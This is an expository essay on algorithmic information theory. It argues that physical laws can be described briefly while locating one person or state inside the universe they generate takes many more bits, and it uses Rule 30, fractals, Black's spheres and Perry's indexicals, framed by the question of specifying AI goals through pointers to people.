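# Description length of physical laws versus the information needed to locate a particular state

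## Description length, and describing a thing as a member of a set

People who build an AI system have to give it a goal, which they can do in two broad ways. They can list what is good, item by item, or they can name a person and tell the system to do what that person would want. The second instruction looks far shorter, but how much shorter it is depends on how much information is needed to identify the person. The words "this person" are enough only for a listener who already shares the speaker's surroundings. A goal written from scratch in mathematics or code has no such listener, so the goal itself has to include the information that identifies the person.

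A simple rule can generate something enormous, and our universe may be an example. If the laws of physics are simple, a short program could in principle compute everything that happens. As with a member of a set, picking out one person in that universe, or one arrangement of matter at one moment, takes further information, possibly more than specifying the laws does.

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by describing what determines them, instead of listing them. In the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, for example, the AI's values are whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

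The indirect approach is appealing because a direct definition looks so long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* takes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake (life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and many more) and denies that one page of Python could encode it. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the benefit of indirection as handing the hard intellectual work to the AI. An indirect definition can also be very short. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good "I" would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. This definition fits on one line, but someone still has to specify who "I" is. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal precise. He did not consider the result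 an adequate solution to AI control, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously end in disaster.

### Measuring a description

Comparing the two kinds of instruction requires a unit of measurement, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the standard definitions. They use one fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, which can imitate any other computer once it has a suitable translator. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a finite object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt, written K(x). Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning no program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends without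 a separate marker.

The first n binary digits of π look random, but a fixed program can compute them from n, which takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to write in self-delimiting form. A million digits therefore need roughly 30 bits beyond the fixed program. The program "print" followed by a string x outputs x, so K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a small overhead. If x has no regularity, no program that outputs it is much shorter than x itself.

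The conditional description length K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is also given y as input, not counting the length of y. Kolmogorov had in mind questions such as how much information the translation of a novel contains relative to the original. The description length of a pair is the description length of the first item plus the conditional description length of the second given the shortest program for the first. In symbols, K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x\*) up to a constant, where x\* is the shortest program for x.

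The choice of reference machine changes K(x) by only a limited amount. Suppose one person measures lengths in LISP and another in Java. A LISP program that translates Java into LISP has some fixed length, so any Java program can be turned into a LISP program by adding that length, and the same holds in the other direction. The two measures of K(x) therefore differ by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that K(x) is an objective attribute of the object. That seems fair for long strings, but the claim is much weaker for short ones because the constant may not be small. If the translator takes several thousand bits, a difference of a few hundred bits between two objects could easily reverse on the other machine.

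K also has the drawback that no program can compute it in general. An upper bound is easy to get, since a 500-bit program that prints x is proof that K(x) is at most 500. A lower bound requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those will still be running, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever halt. A short proof by contradiction shows that K is uncomputable. If some program did compute K, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million. That longer program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

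We can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. Its length eventually falls to K(x), but we can't tell when it has. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, trace Kolmogorov's interest in the time-limited version of K, which counts only programs that finish within t steps. They repeat an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" is a very short description of a number, but finding the number from it took a lot of computation at the time. K does not measure that computation. This matters for universes, because a short program that computes one might take extremely long to run.

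### From lengths to probabilities

Solomonoff wanted to use description length to make predictions, so he needed to turn lengths into probabilities. The universal prior gives each hypothesis x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)), the chance of producing the shortest program for x by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Because programs are self-delimiting, Kraft's inequality guarantees that these weights add up to no more than 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

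Under this prior, a hypothesis whose description is d bits longer gets a weight 2^d times smaller. Ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Every bit reduces the weight by the same factor, whatever it describes, so the weight of a hypothesis of the form "these laws, and this spot within the world they produce" depends on the bits needed to specify both the laws and the spot.

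The main argument for this prior is a theorem comparing it with other priors. For any computable probability distribution f, the universal prior gives every object x a probability of at least f(x) divided by a fixed factor of about 2^K(f). Using it in place of f therefore carries a bounded penalty, which is small if f is simple. The weakness is again the dependence on the reference machine, because a constant number of bits in description length becomes an exponent in the prior. If two people's machines differ by 100 bits on some hypothesis, the weights they give it will differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

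### A set and an index

There is a general recipe for describing a thing that belongs to a collection. Let x be a member of a finite set S. First give a program that lists all the members of S, which takes K(S) bits. Then give the position of x in the list. With |S| members, a position takes log₂|S| binary digits, rounded up, and since the machine already has the list it can work out how many digits to read. A short fixed routine joins the two parts, and the result is

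K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + constant.

Semenov and colleagues illustrate this two-part description with a biased coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0. Suppose it is tossed a thousand times, giving a sequence x, and let S be the set of all thousand-toss sequences with the same number of zeros as x. Specifying that number takes about 10 bits, and specifying the position of x within S takes about 913, so the whole description is about 75 bits shorter than the raw record of the tosses. If S were instead the set of all thousand-toss sequences, the description would save nothing, because that set doesn't reflect the coin's bias, which is the only regularity in the tosses. S can also contain x alone, in which case the position takes zero bits and describing the set takes as many bits as describing x. Changing S can move information between the two parts, but the total cannot fall below K(x),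 apart from the constant.

The recipe gives a ceiling on K(x). A floor for most members of the set comes from counting programs:

1. There is one string of length zero, there are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The strings shorter than n bits number 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1), which is 2^n − 1. So fewer than 2^n programs are shorter than n bits.
2. A program that halts prints one object. So fewer than 2^n objects have a description length below n.
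3. Take a set of N things, and let N be 2^m. Setting n = m − 1, fewer than 2^(m−1) of them, which is half the set, can have a description length below m − 1.
4. At least half the members therefore have K(x) ≥ log₂(N) − 1.

The result also holds when N is not a power of two, because Kraft's inequality allows at most 2^k self-delimiting programs of length k or less, which is fewer than the number of strings of those lengths. The same count shows that fewer than one in a thousand members can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than log₂(N), and fewer than one in a million can have one more than 20 bits shorter. *Algorithmic Statistics* calls members "typical" when their description length is close to the maximum for their set.

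The argument also holds for K(x|y). Whatever y the machine is given, each program still prints one object, so at least half the members of the set still need programs of log₂(N) − 1 bits or more. This is true even if y is a complete list of the set. It is also true for any reference machine. A machine with one member built in can print that member from a short program, but no machine has short programs for most of them. The constant that complicated the comparison of single objects therefore does not affect this bound.

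The counting argument is also limited, since it shows that most members of a set need long descriptions but not which ones. To argue that a particular member is not an exception, one has to know something about it. This will matter for a human being, whose atoms are far from randomly arranged.

The set of all 1,000-bit strings has a much shorter description than nearly all of its members. A program can print the whole set by counting from 0 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 in binary and writing each number with its leading zeros. In Python this takes about fifty characters, or 400 bits as plain text, and a more compact language would need far fewer. The output contains about 10³⁰¹ strings. More than half of them have a description length of at least 999 bits, and fewer than one in a million have one below 980. The exceptions include the string of a thousand zeros and the first thousand binary digits of π. For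 nearly all the others, giving a string's position in the list saves nothing, because the position in binary is the string itself. The program can be short because it doesn't have to specify a particular string, which usually takes about 1,000 bits.

The same is true of infinite objects. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that a short program that never halts can write out every finite beginning of every real number, although most real numbers have no finite description.

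### Laws, initial condition, state and address

Schmidhuber modelled a universe as a sequence of states that begins with the Big Bang, with an algorithm that computes each state from the one before. A *state* is a full configuration of the universe, or of a stated region of it, at one time. The *laws* are the rules that turn one state into the next, and the *initial condition* is the state the laws start from. The *address* is the information that picks one item out of everything the laws generate.

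The program that prints all 1,000-bit strings is a toy universe in this sense. Its initial condition is a row of a thousand zeros, and its only law is "add one". Each string is the state at some step, and its address is the number of that step, which takes about a thousand bits to write down for a typical string.

Addresses are not always so long. Semenov and colleagues mention celestial mechanics, which accounts for several centuries of planetary observations using the planets' masses and their positions and velocities at one moment. The laws are short, and the initial condition is a small table of numbers. Three centuries contain about 110,000 days, so the address of the planets' arrangement on a particular day is a date, which takes 17 bits to specify.

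## Why a universe can be simpler than one thing inside it

In the planetary example the address is the short part, since a date is much shorter than the table of masses, positions and velocities. For the universe as a whole, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the address is longer than the laws. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a program that starts from the laws of physics and simulates all of space, all of time and every quantum branch (each of the histories that exist side by side if every possible quantum outcome occurs). He gives the description length of all this as 500 bits, a placeholder for however many bits the true laws take as equations on a sheet of paper. Earth by itself would have a much greater description length, because a program that prints only Earth needs the laws plus directions to Earth, and in a big universe those directions are long. Yudkowsky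 compares directing someone to a city with directing them to one grain of sand on one of its beaches.

He was replying to a claim that a self-improving AI must take in data from outside, because a closed system can't gain complexity. He answered that description length has little to do with ability. A 400-bit program might generate a civilization spanning galaxies, yet the person who wrote the program would have a greater description length than the civilization, because describing that person means picking out one particular brain from all the possible ones. "Simple" in this sense only means that a short program can generate the thing. For example, a short program can go through all possible proofs in order until it reaches a proof of Fermat's last theorem, so that proof has a short description even though no mathematician would call it simple.

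The argument rests on five premises:

1. The laws are short.
2. The initial condition is short.
3. The laws and the initial condition together generate everything that happens, without further input.
4. A program that prints one planet or one person still has to select it.
5. Most selections from a large collection have no short description.

Nobody can yet prove the first premise, because nobody has a complete set of laws. The equations physicists do have are short, but they contain measured constants, and a constant with patternless digits would take infinitely many bits to write in full. Yudkowsky suggests that if the universe is not discrete, the program can calculate it to some fantastically large number of digits. That number can have a short description, but a program that used a patternless constant to that precision would have to contain all of those digits. The premise therefore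 also requires that the constants have short descriptions, or that only their first few digits matter.

### Tegmark's two examples

Twelve years earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark made a similar argument in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?* (1996). He illustrated it with the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification. Each point of the plane represents a complex number c. It belongs to the set if the values of z do not grow without limit when z starts at 0 and is repeatedly replaced with z² + c. For c = −1, the values alternate between 0 and −1 forever, so −1 belongs to the set. For c = 1, they run 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keep growing, so 1 does not.

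A program needs only this rule to draw the whole image. To draw one particular swirl, it also needs the swirl's location, as Yudkowsky points out using the same fractal. The set fits inside a square four units wide. A window one billionth of a unit wide has about four billion possible positions in each direction, so specifying one window takes about 64 bits. Each further doubling of the magnification adds two bits.

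Tegmark's claim that a short program can determine whether any given point belongs to the set may be slightly too strong. Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, cites the physicist Roger Penrose's warning that there may be no algorithm that settles every point in finite time. A program can confirm that a point lies outside the set by running until the values grow large enough, but it might run forever for some points inside the set. This makes little difference to the example, since a program that stops after a fixed number of repetitions is still short and draws a good image.

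Tegmark's other example is the interval between 0 and 1, which contains less information than almost any single number in it. The interval has a very short description, but a number drawn from it at random almost always has infinitely many patternless digits. There are only as many finite programs as there are fractions, and a set of numbers that size takes up no length on the interval, so the chance of drawing a number that some finite program specifies is zero.

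### Whether the universe began simply

Neither the fractal nor the interval has an initial condition. Chen, a philosopher of physics, describes a toy universe in which matter is distributed over a two-dimensional spacetime in the pattern of the Mandelbrot set. One law fixes everything in that universe at once. Our own laws seem different, because they turn one state into the next and so need a state to start from.

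Yudkowsky doesn't mention this requirement, and writes that printing the entire universe takes only the laws. Tegmark explicitly assumes that the early universe was symmetrical enough for its state to take little information to describe. He notes in support that cosmologists usually model the early variations in density as a random field with the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. A single function then describes the whole collection of such fields. It gives how closely the densities at two points match, depending on the distance between them. Tegmark admits that this function describes the collection, while our universe would have started from one field in it. He responds by appealing to quantum mechanics without collapse, in which all the fields occur together.

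Chen reaches the same difficulty by asking when laws permit exactly one history, a property he calls strong determinism. Any deterministic theory gains this property if we add a law that lists the exact state of the universe at one moment. For N particles of equal mass under Newtonian gravity, the list contains 6N real numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Chen rejects such a law because it is far too complicated. Many physicists and philosophers instead accept the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This is short to state, but infinitely many exact states satisfy it. In *The Cosmic Void*, Chen (2021) considers it unlikely that a simple law could pick out one of the complicated states.

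So the problem of selecting one member of a set arises at the first moment. Chen avoids it with his Initial Projection Hypothesis. The quantum states that satisfy the Past Hypothesis form a subspace, and Chen takes the initial state to be an even mixture over that subspace (formally, the projection onto it divided by its dimension). He argues that this is as simple as the Past Hypothesis, which seems right, because specifying the mixture doesn't require choosing a member.

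The saving depends on the many-worlds view, however. As Chen describes it, every history that the Past Hypothesis allows then occurs somewhere in the multiverse. To single out our own history, we have to put the information that would have specified our initial state into the address. Chen's *The Wentaculus* (2022) also considers a Bohmian version, in which particles have definite positions as well as a quantum state, and the laws don't explain the particles' initial arrangement. Chen argues that these theories all make the same predictions, provided the many-worlds view can account for probabilities. If so, we can't determine by experiment whether premise 2 is true.

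Suppose premise 2 is false, and specifying the initial condition takes a million bits. If the laws are reversible and the initial condition has no shorter description, the shortest description of the whole history would also take about a million bits. A region small enough to list in 10,000 bits would be far simpler than the universe around it. Listing a region's contents always works and never takes more bits than the contents do, so a small region can't fit Tegmark's claim that an observer's description of the world would inherit all the complexity of the Big Bang and add more. Without premise 2, then, Earth may well be simpler than the universe. Specifying a region's address, as opposed to its contents, takes about log₂N bits for most of N regions, however complicated the initial condition was.

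### What running the laws adds

Yudkowsky writes that a closed system without a source of true randomness can never increase in description length. This is almost correct. To print the state at time t, a program needs the laws, the initial condition and t, plus a fixed routine that applies the laws t times:

K(state at t) ≤ K(laws) + K(initial condition) + K(t) + constant.

Writing down the running time t takes a little over log₂t bits, so doubling t adds about one bit. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, make the same point about systems with a simple law and a simple start, where describing the state essentially means describing t. They credit the physicist Wojciech Zurek with showing that the description therefore grows only logarithmically with time. A single state usually takes more bits to describe than the complete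 history, because a program that prints the history doesn't need to specify when to stop.

The same paper has a toy gas on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each either empty or holding one particle. At first all the particles fill a rectangle in one corner, and describing the state mostly means giving the rectangle's two side lengths. For a block of 700 by 700 cells, this takes about 19 bits. After mixing, the gas looks like a random arrangement, which would take about a million bits to describe. But if a short deterministic law did the mixing in a billion steps, a short program can produce the mixed state, and it needs only about 30 bits more than the law and the starting block. Ordinary compression software would still need close to a million bits.

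Janzing and colleagues also prove that the description length of a closed, reversible system can't fall if its initial state has no information in common with its law. They connect this to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy tends to increase. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, object that the possible change in description length is too small to account for the second law. They show that, for a reversible law f, the description lengths of a state x and its successor f(x) differ by at most K(f), the description length of the law, plus a constant. One bit corresponds to about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so no deterministic law that anyone could feasibly write down would change the entropy by a physically meaningful amount.

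Ice still melts, though, and its entropy rises a lot. Ebtekar and Hutter explain this by saying that physical entropy belongs to states recorded with limited precision, and that the dynamics are effectively random at this level. A toy system shows where the extra information can come from. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 in binary, the law deletes the first digit after the point at each step, and an observer writes down that digit before each deletion. After a thousand steps, the observer has a thousand digits. If the initial number had patternless digits, the record takes about a thousand bits to describe, although the law is very short. If the initial number was the fractional part of π, a short program prints the whole record. All the apparent growth comes from digits that were already in the initial condition, so premise 3 holds for what observers see only if premise 2 also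 holds.

Premise 3 is false if quantum measurements have truly random single outcomes. Tegmark accepts that each measurement of a particle's spin in his example would then add one bit to the description of the universe, and that his argument would fail.

### A small universe to count in

The last two premises are about selection, and they are easier to check in a universe small enough to count. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells together with a rule for computing the next row. In the simplest kind, the new colour of a cell depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule gives one new colour for each, so the rule takes 8 bits to specify. Rule 30 has the bits 00011110, which is 30 in binary. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes it as a formula:

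new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where black is 1, white is 0, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The rule is known for how disorderly its output looks. *Statistical equilibrium in deterministic cellular automata* (2015) credits Stephen Wolfram with noticing that it produces seemingly unpredictable patterns even from a simple start.

Let the initial condition be one black cell in an endless white row. The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, so the rows contain 1, 3, 5, 7 cells and so on, and the first n rows contain n² cells. About a million steps give 2²⁰ rows, which contain 2⁴⁰ cells, or roughly 1.1 trillion. A Python program that prints them all takes about fifty characters, or 400 bits as plain text. Most of those bits encode Python syntax, and very few specify the rule and the single black cell.

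Numbering the cells from the top gives each one a 40-bit address, about five times as long as the rule. No other scheme can do much better, because the counting argument in the previous section shows that at least half the cells need 39 bits or more.

Suppose we want to describe a particular stretch of 10,000 neighbouring cells in one row. Listing their colours takes 10,000 bits. Pointing to them takes 40 bits for the first cell, about 14 for the length and 400 for the program that generates the pattern, which is less than 500 in total. Pointing takes far fewer bits because at most 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 cells can occur in the pattern. This method can't describe the others, which are nearly all the strings of that length.

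For 16 cells the result reverses, because listing them takes 16 bits while the address of the first cell alone takes 40. But there are only 2¹⁶ possible patterns of 16 cells and nearly 2⁴⁰ places where one could start, so if we treat the cells as coin flips, each pattern occurs about 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) times. Philosophers call the pattern a *type* and each occurrence of it a *token*. The 16 bits specify the type, and specifying one particular token takes another 24, for a total of 40 again.

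This also shows a gap in premise 4. A program that prints Earth doesn't have to generate the universe and then find Earth in it, since it could list Earth's atoms instead. Earth's description length can't exceed the length of the shorter program by more than a small constant. Yudkowsky himself says that with all the quantum branches, finding Earth would take about as much information as specifying the positions of its atoms directly, in which case using the laws shortens the description very little. Printing a planet exactly like Earth is also a different task from specifying which of several identical planets is meant, and only the second always requires a selection.

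The coin-flip assumption is only approximately true. A 400-bit program prints all the cells, so they are not random in the sense of having no short description. It's also unclear how closely they resemble coin flips statistically. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that each later cell is black with probability exactly one half if the starting row is random, but the theorem does not cover a start from one black cell. For that start, some of the pattern is quite regular. The diagonals along its two edges eventually repeat, although Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proves that the repeating blocks get longer without limit further in. Condrey proves that no column settles permanently on one colour, but as of September 2026 it was not known whether the centre column ever starts repeating.

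So 2²⁴ is an estimate, and some patterns must occur more often than others, but the total of 40 bits doesn't depend on that estimate. If a pattern occurs at a fraction f of the 2⁴⁰ places, a code that gives common patterns short names can specify it in about log₂(1/f) bits. Choosing one of its occurrences takes log₂(f × 2⁴⁰) bits. These add up to 40 for any f, because a more common pattern has a shorter name but more occurrences to choose from.

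In this universe the 40-bit address is longer than the rule but only a tenth as long as the whole Python program. The address becomes longer than the program if we run the program for longer. Changing the number of rows from 2²⁰ to 2³⁰⁰ adds one character to the program, and the pattern then has 2⁶⁰⁰ cells, so most of their addresses take about 600 bits. The same happens with any short program that keeps producing new things. Once it has produced many more than 2^L of them, where L is the program's length in bits, most of their addresses are longer than the program.

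Some addresses stay short however long the program runs. The black cell at the top has a very short address, and so does the centre cell of row 2²⁹⁹, although it is far down the pattern. The argument therefore proves that an address can take more bits than the laws, and that in a large enough universe most addresses do. It doesn't prove this for Earth or any particular person, because either might be an exception.

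## Coordinates, descriptions and demonstratives as ways of singling something out

In the Rule 30 pattern, a cell's address was its number, counting from the top. Most things don't come with a number, but people can still single them out. A librarian can identify a book by coordinates (the fifth book on the third shelf), by a description (a red book about bees), or by a demonstrative (pointing and saying "this one").

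Coordinates and demonstratives are *pointers*. They pick out a thing, called the pointer's *referent*, by where it is or by its relation to something known, without stating what it is like. A description states, at least in part, what the thing is like.

Specifying one of N places by its coordinates takes about log₂N bits. In a cube with 1,024 positions along each edge, a position takes 10 bits in each of three directions, or 30 bits in all, and the cube has 2³⁰ positions. Doubling the edges adds three bits and gives eight times as many positions, so coordinates lengthen at the same rate as the numbers in a numbered list of the positions. The number of bits is the same whether the place is empty or occupied by a person.

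Coordinates also need an origin, a direction for each axis and a unit of length. A program that simulates a universe has these because it stores the state in some order. Someone living in that universe has to fix the origin another way, for example by describing an object ("the observatory at Greenwich") or by saying "here".

A program uses a description by going through the places one by one and checking what it finds. It needs the description, a short search routine and, if m things fit, another log₂m bits to choose among them. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but description length doesn't include running time. For ordinary contents the total is about the same as for coordinates, as it was for the 16-cell patterns in Rule 30. A description saves bits when it is short and very few things fit it. "The tallest mountain on the planet" normally fits one mountain, however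 many mountains the planet has. Defining a mountain in terms of physics may take many bits, but the definition doesn't get longer on a bigger planet.

A demonstrative such as "this" takes only a few bits, and the same few bits work for any book in any library, because the listener can see where the speaker is pointing. The conditional description length K(x|y) of a book x is small if y includes the direction of the speaker's finger. If y is only the catalogue of a library with N books, picking out a typical book still takes about log₂N bits. "The person who wrote these words" works in a similar way for a reader who holds the page and can trace where it came from. If two strangers write that phrase in two letters, the two tokens of the same type have different referents. A program on the reference machine has no surroundings, so the word "this" would not single anything out.

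A speaker can use a demonstrative successfully without knowing the coordinates. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, gives the example of seeing a red wall about a metre ahead. He can see that the wall is in front of him, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is near a red wall on 22 January 2026. If he had forgotten the date or his own name, he couldn't recover it by looking at the wall, but he could still point and say "that wall".

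### How long a fingerprint has to be

A long enough description should fit only one thing. How long it has to be depends on how many places there are:

1. Suppose there are N places whose contents are independent coin flips, and we copy down a pattern of k bits from one of them.
2. Each of the other places has a chance of 2^(−k) of showing the same pattern.
3. The average number of accidental matches is therefore (N − 1)/2^k, and the chance of at least one match can't exceed this number.
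4. If k is s bits more than log₂N, the chance is below 2^(−s).

With 2⁴⁰ places, a 40-bit pattern has one accidental match on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. With 50 bits the chance falls below one in a thousand, and with 60 bits below one in a million. A pattern slightly longer than log₂N bits, where N is the number of places, therefore almost certainly identifies the place it came from.

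This calculation gives the number of bits needed to distinguish one chosen place from the rest. Distinguishing every place from every other takes about twice as many bits, because N places form nearly N²/2 pairs, any of which could match. For 2⁴⁰ places there are about 2⁷⁹ pairs, so even with 80-bit patterns the expected number of matching pairs is about one half.

Real contents are rarely as random as coin flips, and when they aren't, a pattern's rarity matters more than its length. If 1 comes up twice as often as 0, a typical pattern needs about 44 digits to be as rare as a particular sequence of 40 coin flips, and a run of ones needs 69. The opening "Dear Sir or Madam" takes more than 100 bits as plain text, but it does little to identify a letter because many letters begin that way.

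Copying is a more serious problem, because it makes the contents of different places depend on each other. The first page of a novel has far more bits than it needs to rule out an accidental match, but a print run of 5,000 puts the same page in 5,000 places. Choosing one copy takes about 12 more bits. Adding the second page to the fingerprint doesn't help, since every copy has that too, but a coffee stain or the address of the house where the book is kept would. Anyone who knows a fingerprint can also copy it deliberately, which is a weakness in any goal that relies on one. The search instruction contains the fingerprint too, so if it is stored inside the world that the program searches, the program may find the instruction first.

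### When a theory contains many observers

Under the universal prior, the number of bits needed to single out an observer affects how much weight each theory of the universe gets. Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher illustrates the underlying issue. Physicists have two equally simple theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before the physicists can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely, because it contains a trillion times as many people they could turn out to be.

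Someone using the universal prior wouldn't accept this. A hypothesis has to predict one particular stream of observations, so it must specify both the laws and whose observations they are. Choosing one of a trillion people takes about 40 bits, which makes each hypothesis that specifies one of them about a trillion times less probable. There are a trillion such hypotheses, so the two factors cancel.

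A self-delimiting code can use fewer bits for "person 1" than for "person 10,000,000,000", but the order in which we number people is arbitrary. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the numbers together can't exceed 1, so just making the list longer can't increase a theory's weight by a factor of a trillion.

A theory's weight depends on how the program finds the observer. Suppose the program uses coordinates in a universe with V places, n of which contain an observer with exactly the right observations. Each address has a weight of about 1/V, so the n addresses together contribute about n/V, which is the density of such observers in space. Doubling both V and n leaves this density unchanged. Spreading the same observers over a thousand times as much space makes each address about 10 bits longer and reduces the theory's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

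A program that searches for observers of a certain kind can skip empty space. If m observers fit its description and n of them have the right observations, those n contribute a total of n/m, their share among similar observers. Scattering the observers more widely doesn't change this share. But if a theory adds a thousand look-alikes with other experiences for each observer that fits the description, the share falls by a factor of about a thousand, even though the density in space of observers with the right observations need not change.

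The universal prior counts both programs that locate an observer by coordinates and programs that do so by description, and the method that gives shorter programs contributes most. Neither method favours the more populous theory if that theory describes a bigger universe with the same mixture of contents. Coordinates would favour a theory that packed more identical observers into the same space, but theories that fit what we see around us can't differ much in how densely they pack them, since we would notice copies of ourselves nearby.

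### Things that no description separates

A search only works if some description fits one thing and not the others. The philosopher Max Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, imagined a universe where no description does this. It contains only two iron spheres of the same temperature and colour. Each is a mile in diameter and two miles from the centre of a sphere like itself, so anything true of one is true of the other.

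Black wrote the paper as a dialogue. Speaker A believes that two things can never share all their properties, and speaker B offers the spheres as a counterexample. When A wants to discuss one sphere and call it *a*, B asks which one he means. A suggests that a visitor could see one sphere on his left and name it, but B replies that a visitor would change the universe. Talking about the sphere that a visitor would mark first doesn't help either. B compares this to talking about the first daisy on his lawn that a child would pick if a child came along, which doesn't distinguish any daisy from the rest.

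A objects that the story is meaningless because nobody could ever verify that there are two spheres. B answers that we can sometimes count things without telling them apart. For example, two magnetic poles very close together produce a field that shows there are two, even if nobody can examine them separately. This answers A's demand for verification well, but A could still insist that Black has described a single sphere located in two places. Even if A were right, it wouldn't matter much here, because no description would single out either location.

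The example doesn't require such an empty universe. B suggests a universe in which everything on one side of a plane has an exact duplicate on the other, including the Battle of Waterloo. A points out that one Napoleon would have his heart on the left and the other on the right. B then proposes duplicating everything on the opposite side of a central point instead, and claims that this keeps left and right the same. This is wrong in three dimensions, where reflection through a point also swaps left and right. Rotating everything by half a turn around a line would avoid the problem, so B's example works with that change.

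A program that simulates the two spheres stores their positions as numbers, so it can select one with a single bit by choosing the sphere whose first coordinate is positive. But another program could simulate the same universe with the axis reversed, and the same bit would then select the other sphere. The bit picks out an entry in the program's memory, and nothing in the universe determines which sphere that entry represents. Even a one-bit address can therefore single out a sphere only if some asymmetry distinguishes the two.

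Black's universes are artificial, but the philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a similar problem about our own in *Individuals* (1959). However fully we describe something out of sight, a distant region might contain another thing that fits the description, in matching surroundings. Strawson's solution, as Bayne explains in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (2005), is to link the description to something the speaker can identify demonstratively. "Napoleon's last battle" might fit events in two regions far apart, but only one of them took place on the planet where the speaker is standing. Strawson suggests that all reference to absent things may depend on a demonstrative at some point.

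The fingerprint calculation shows that if a region's contents take a million random bits to describe, an accidental duplicate becomes likely only when there are about 2^1,000,000 such regions. In any universe much smaller than that, a long description is enough in practice without a demonstrative. The dependence on demonstratives that Strawson describes then concerns what could go wrong in principle. But in an infinite universe with random contents, every finite pattern occurs infinitely often, so no finite description of a region's contents has only one match. "The nearest match to here" may still have only one, because "here" refers to the speaker's location.

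### Whether a complete description leaves out where one is

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry presents several cases in which a complete description of the world seems to leave something out. In one, he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

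An *indexical* is a word like "I", "now" or "here", whose referent depends on who says it, when and where. Perry argues that some indexicals are essential, because replacing them with names or descriptions spoils the explanation of what people do. His belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A more specific description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi", has the same defect, because he would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not even fit him, since he could have shaved and gone to a different supermarket.

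It also isn't enough for the belief to be about the right person. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees his reflection, takes it for another shopper and says, truly, "he is making a mess". This belief is about Perry, but it would make him walk faster to catch the man.

The example closest to an address is a hiker lost in the wilderness that his own guidebook describes. He knows the way out from Gilmore Lake, but he can't tell whether he is beside Gilmore Lake, Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake. Two lost campers could agree about every sentence in the guidebook and still disagree about where they are. If the three lakes are equally likely, the hiker lacks log₂3 (about 1.6) bits of information, and more detail about the lakes will help only if he compares it with what he sees.

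If he does compare them, he is searching the guidebook for a place that matches his view. A complete guidebook and a distinctive view would then give him his location. If m places had exactly the same view, he would still lack log₂m bits, and in a duplicated universe like Black's he could never get the last bit. So whether a complete description leaves out a person's location depends partly on how unusual their surroundings are.

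Perry is concerned with how a belief leads to action, so his point holds even if the search finds a single match. The author could learn from the book that a hiker with such a view is beside Gilmore Lake, but he won't start walking until he believes that he is that hiker. Description length doesn't measure this last step, because it measures how many possibilities remain, and selecting the only candidate takes zero bits.

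Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state of believing it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will probably check their own trolley, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. He therefore doesn't conclude that the guidebook omits a fact. He admits that he has no knockdown argument against the view that "I am making a mess" expresses a fact only he can grasp, but he believes in one common world and thinks his cases don't force him to give up that belief.

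The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic of essential indexicals is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that they exist, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979. The argument about addresses requires only that several places could fit everything a description includes. Both sides can accept this, so the argument doesn't depend on which of them is right.

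### Starting from the observer

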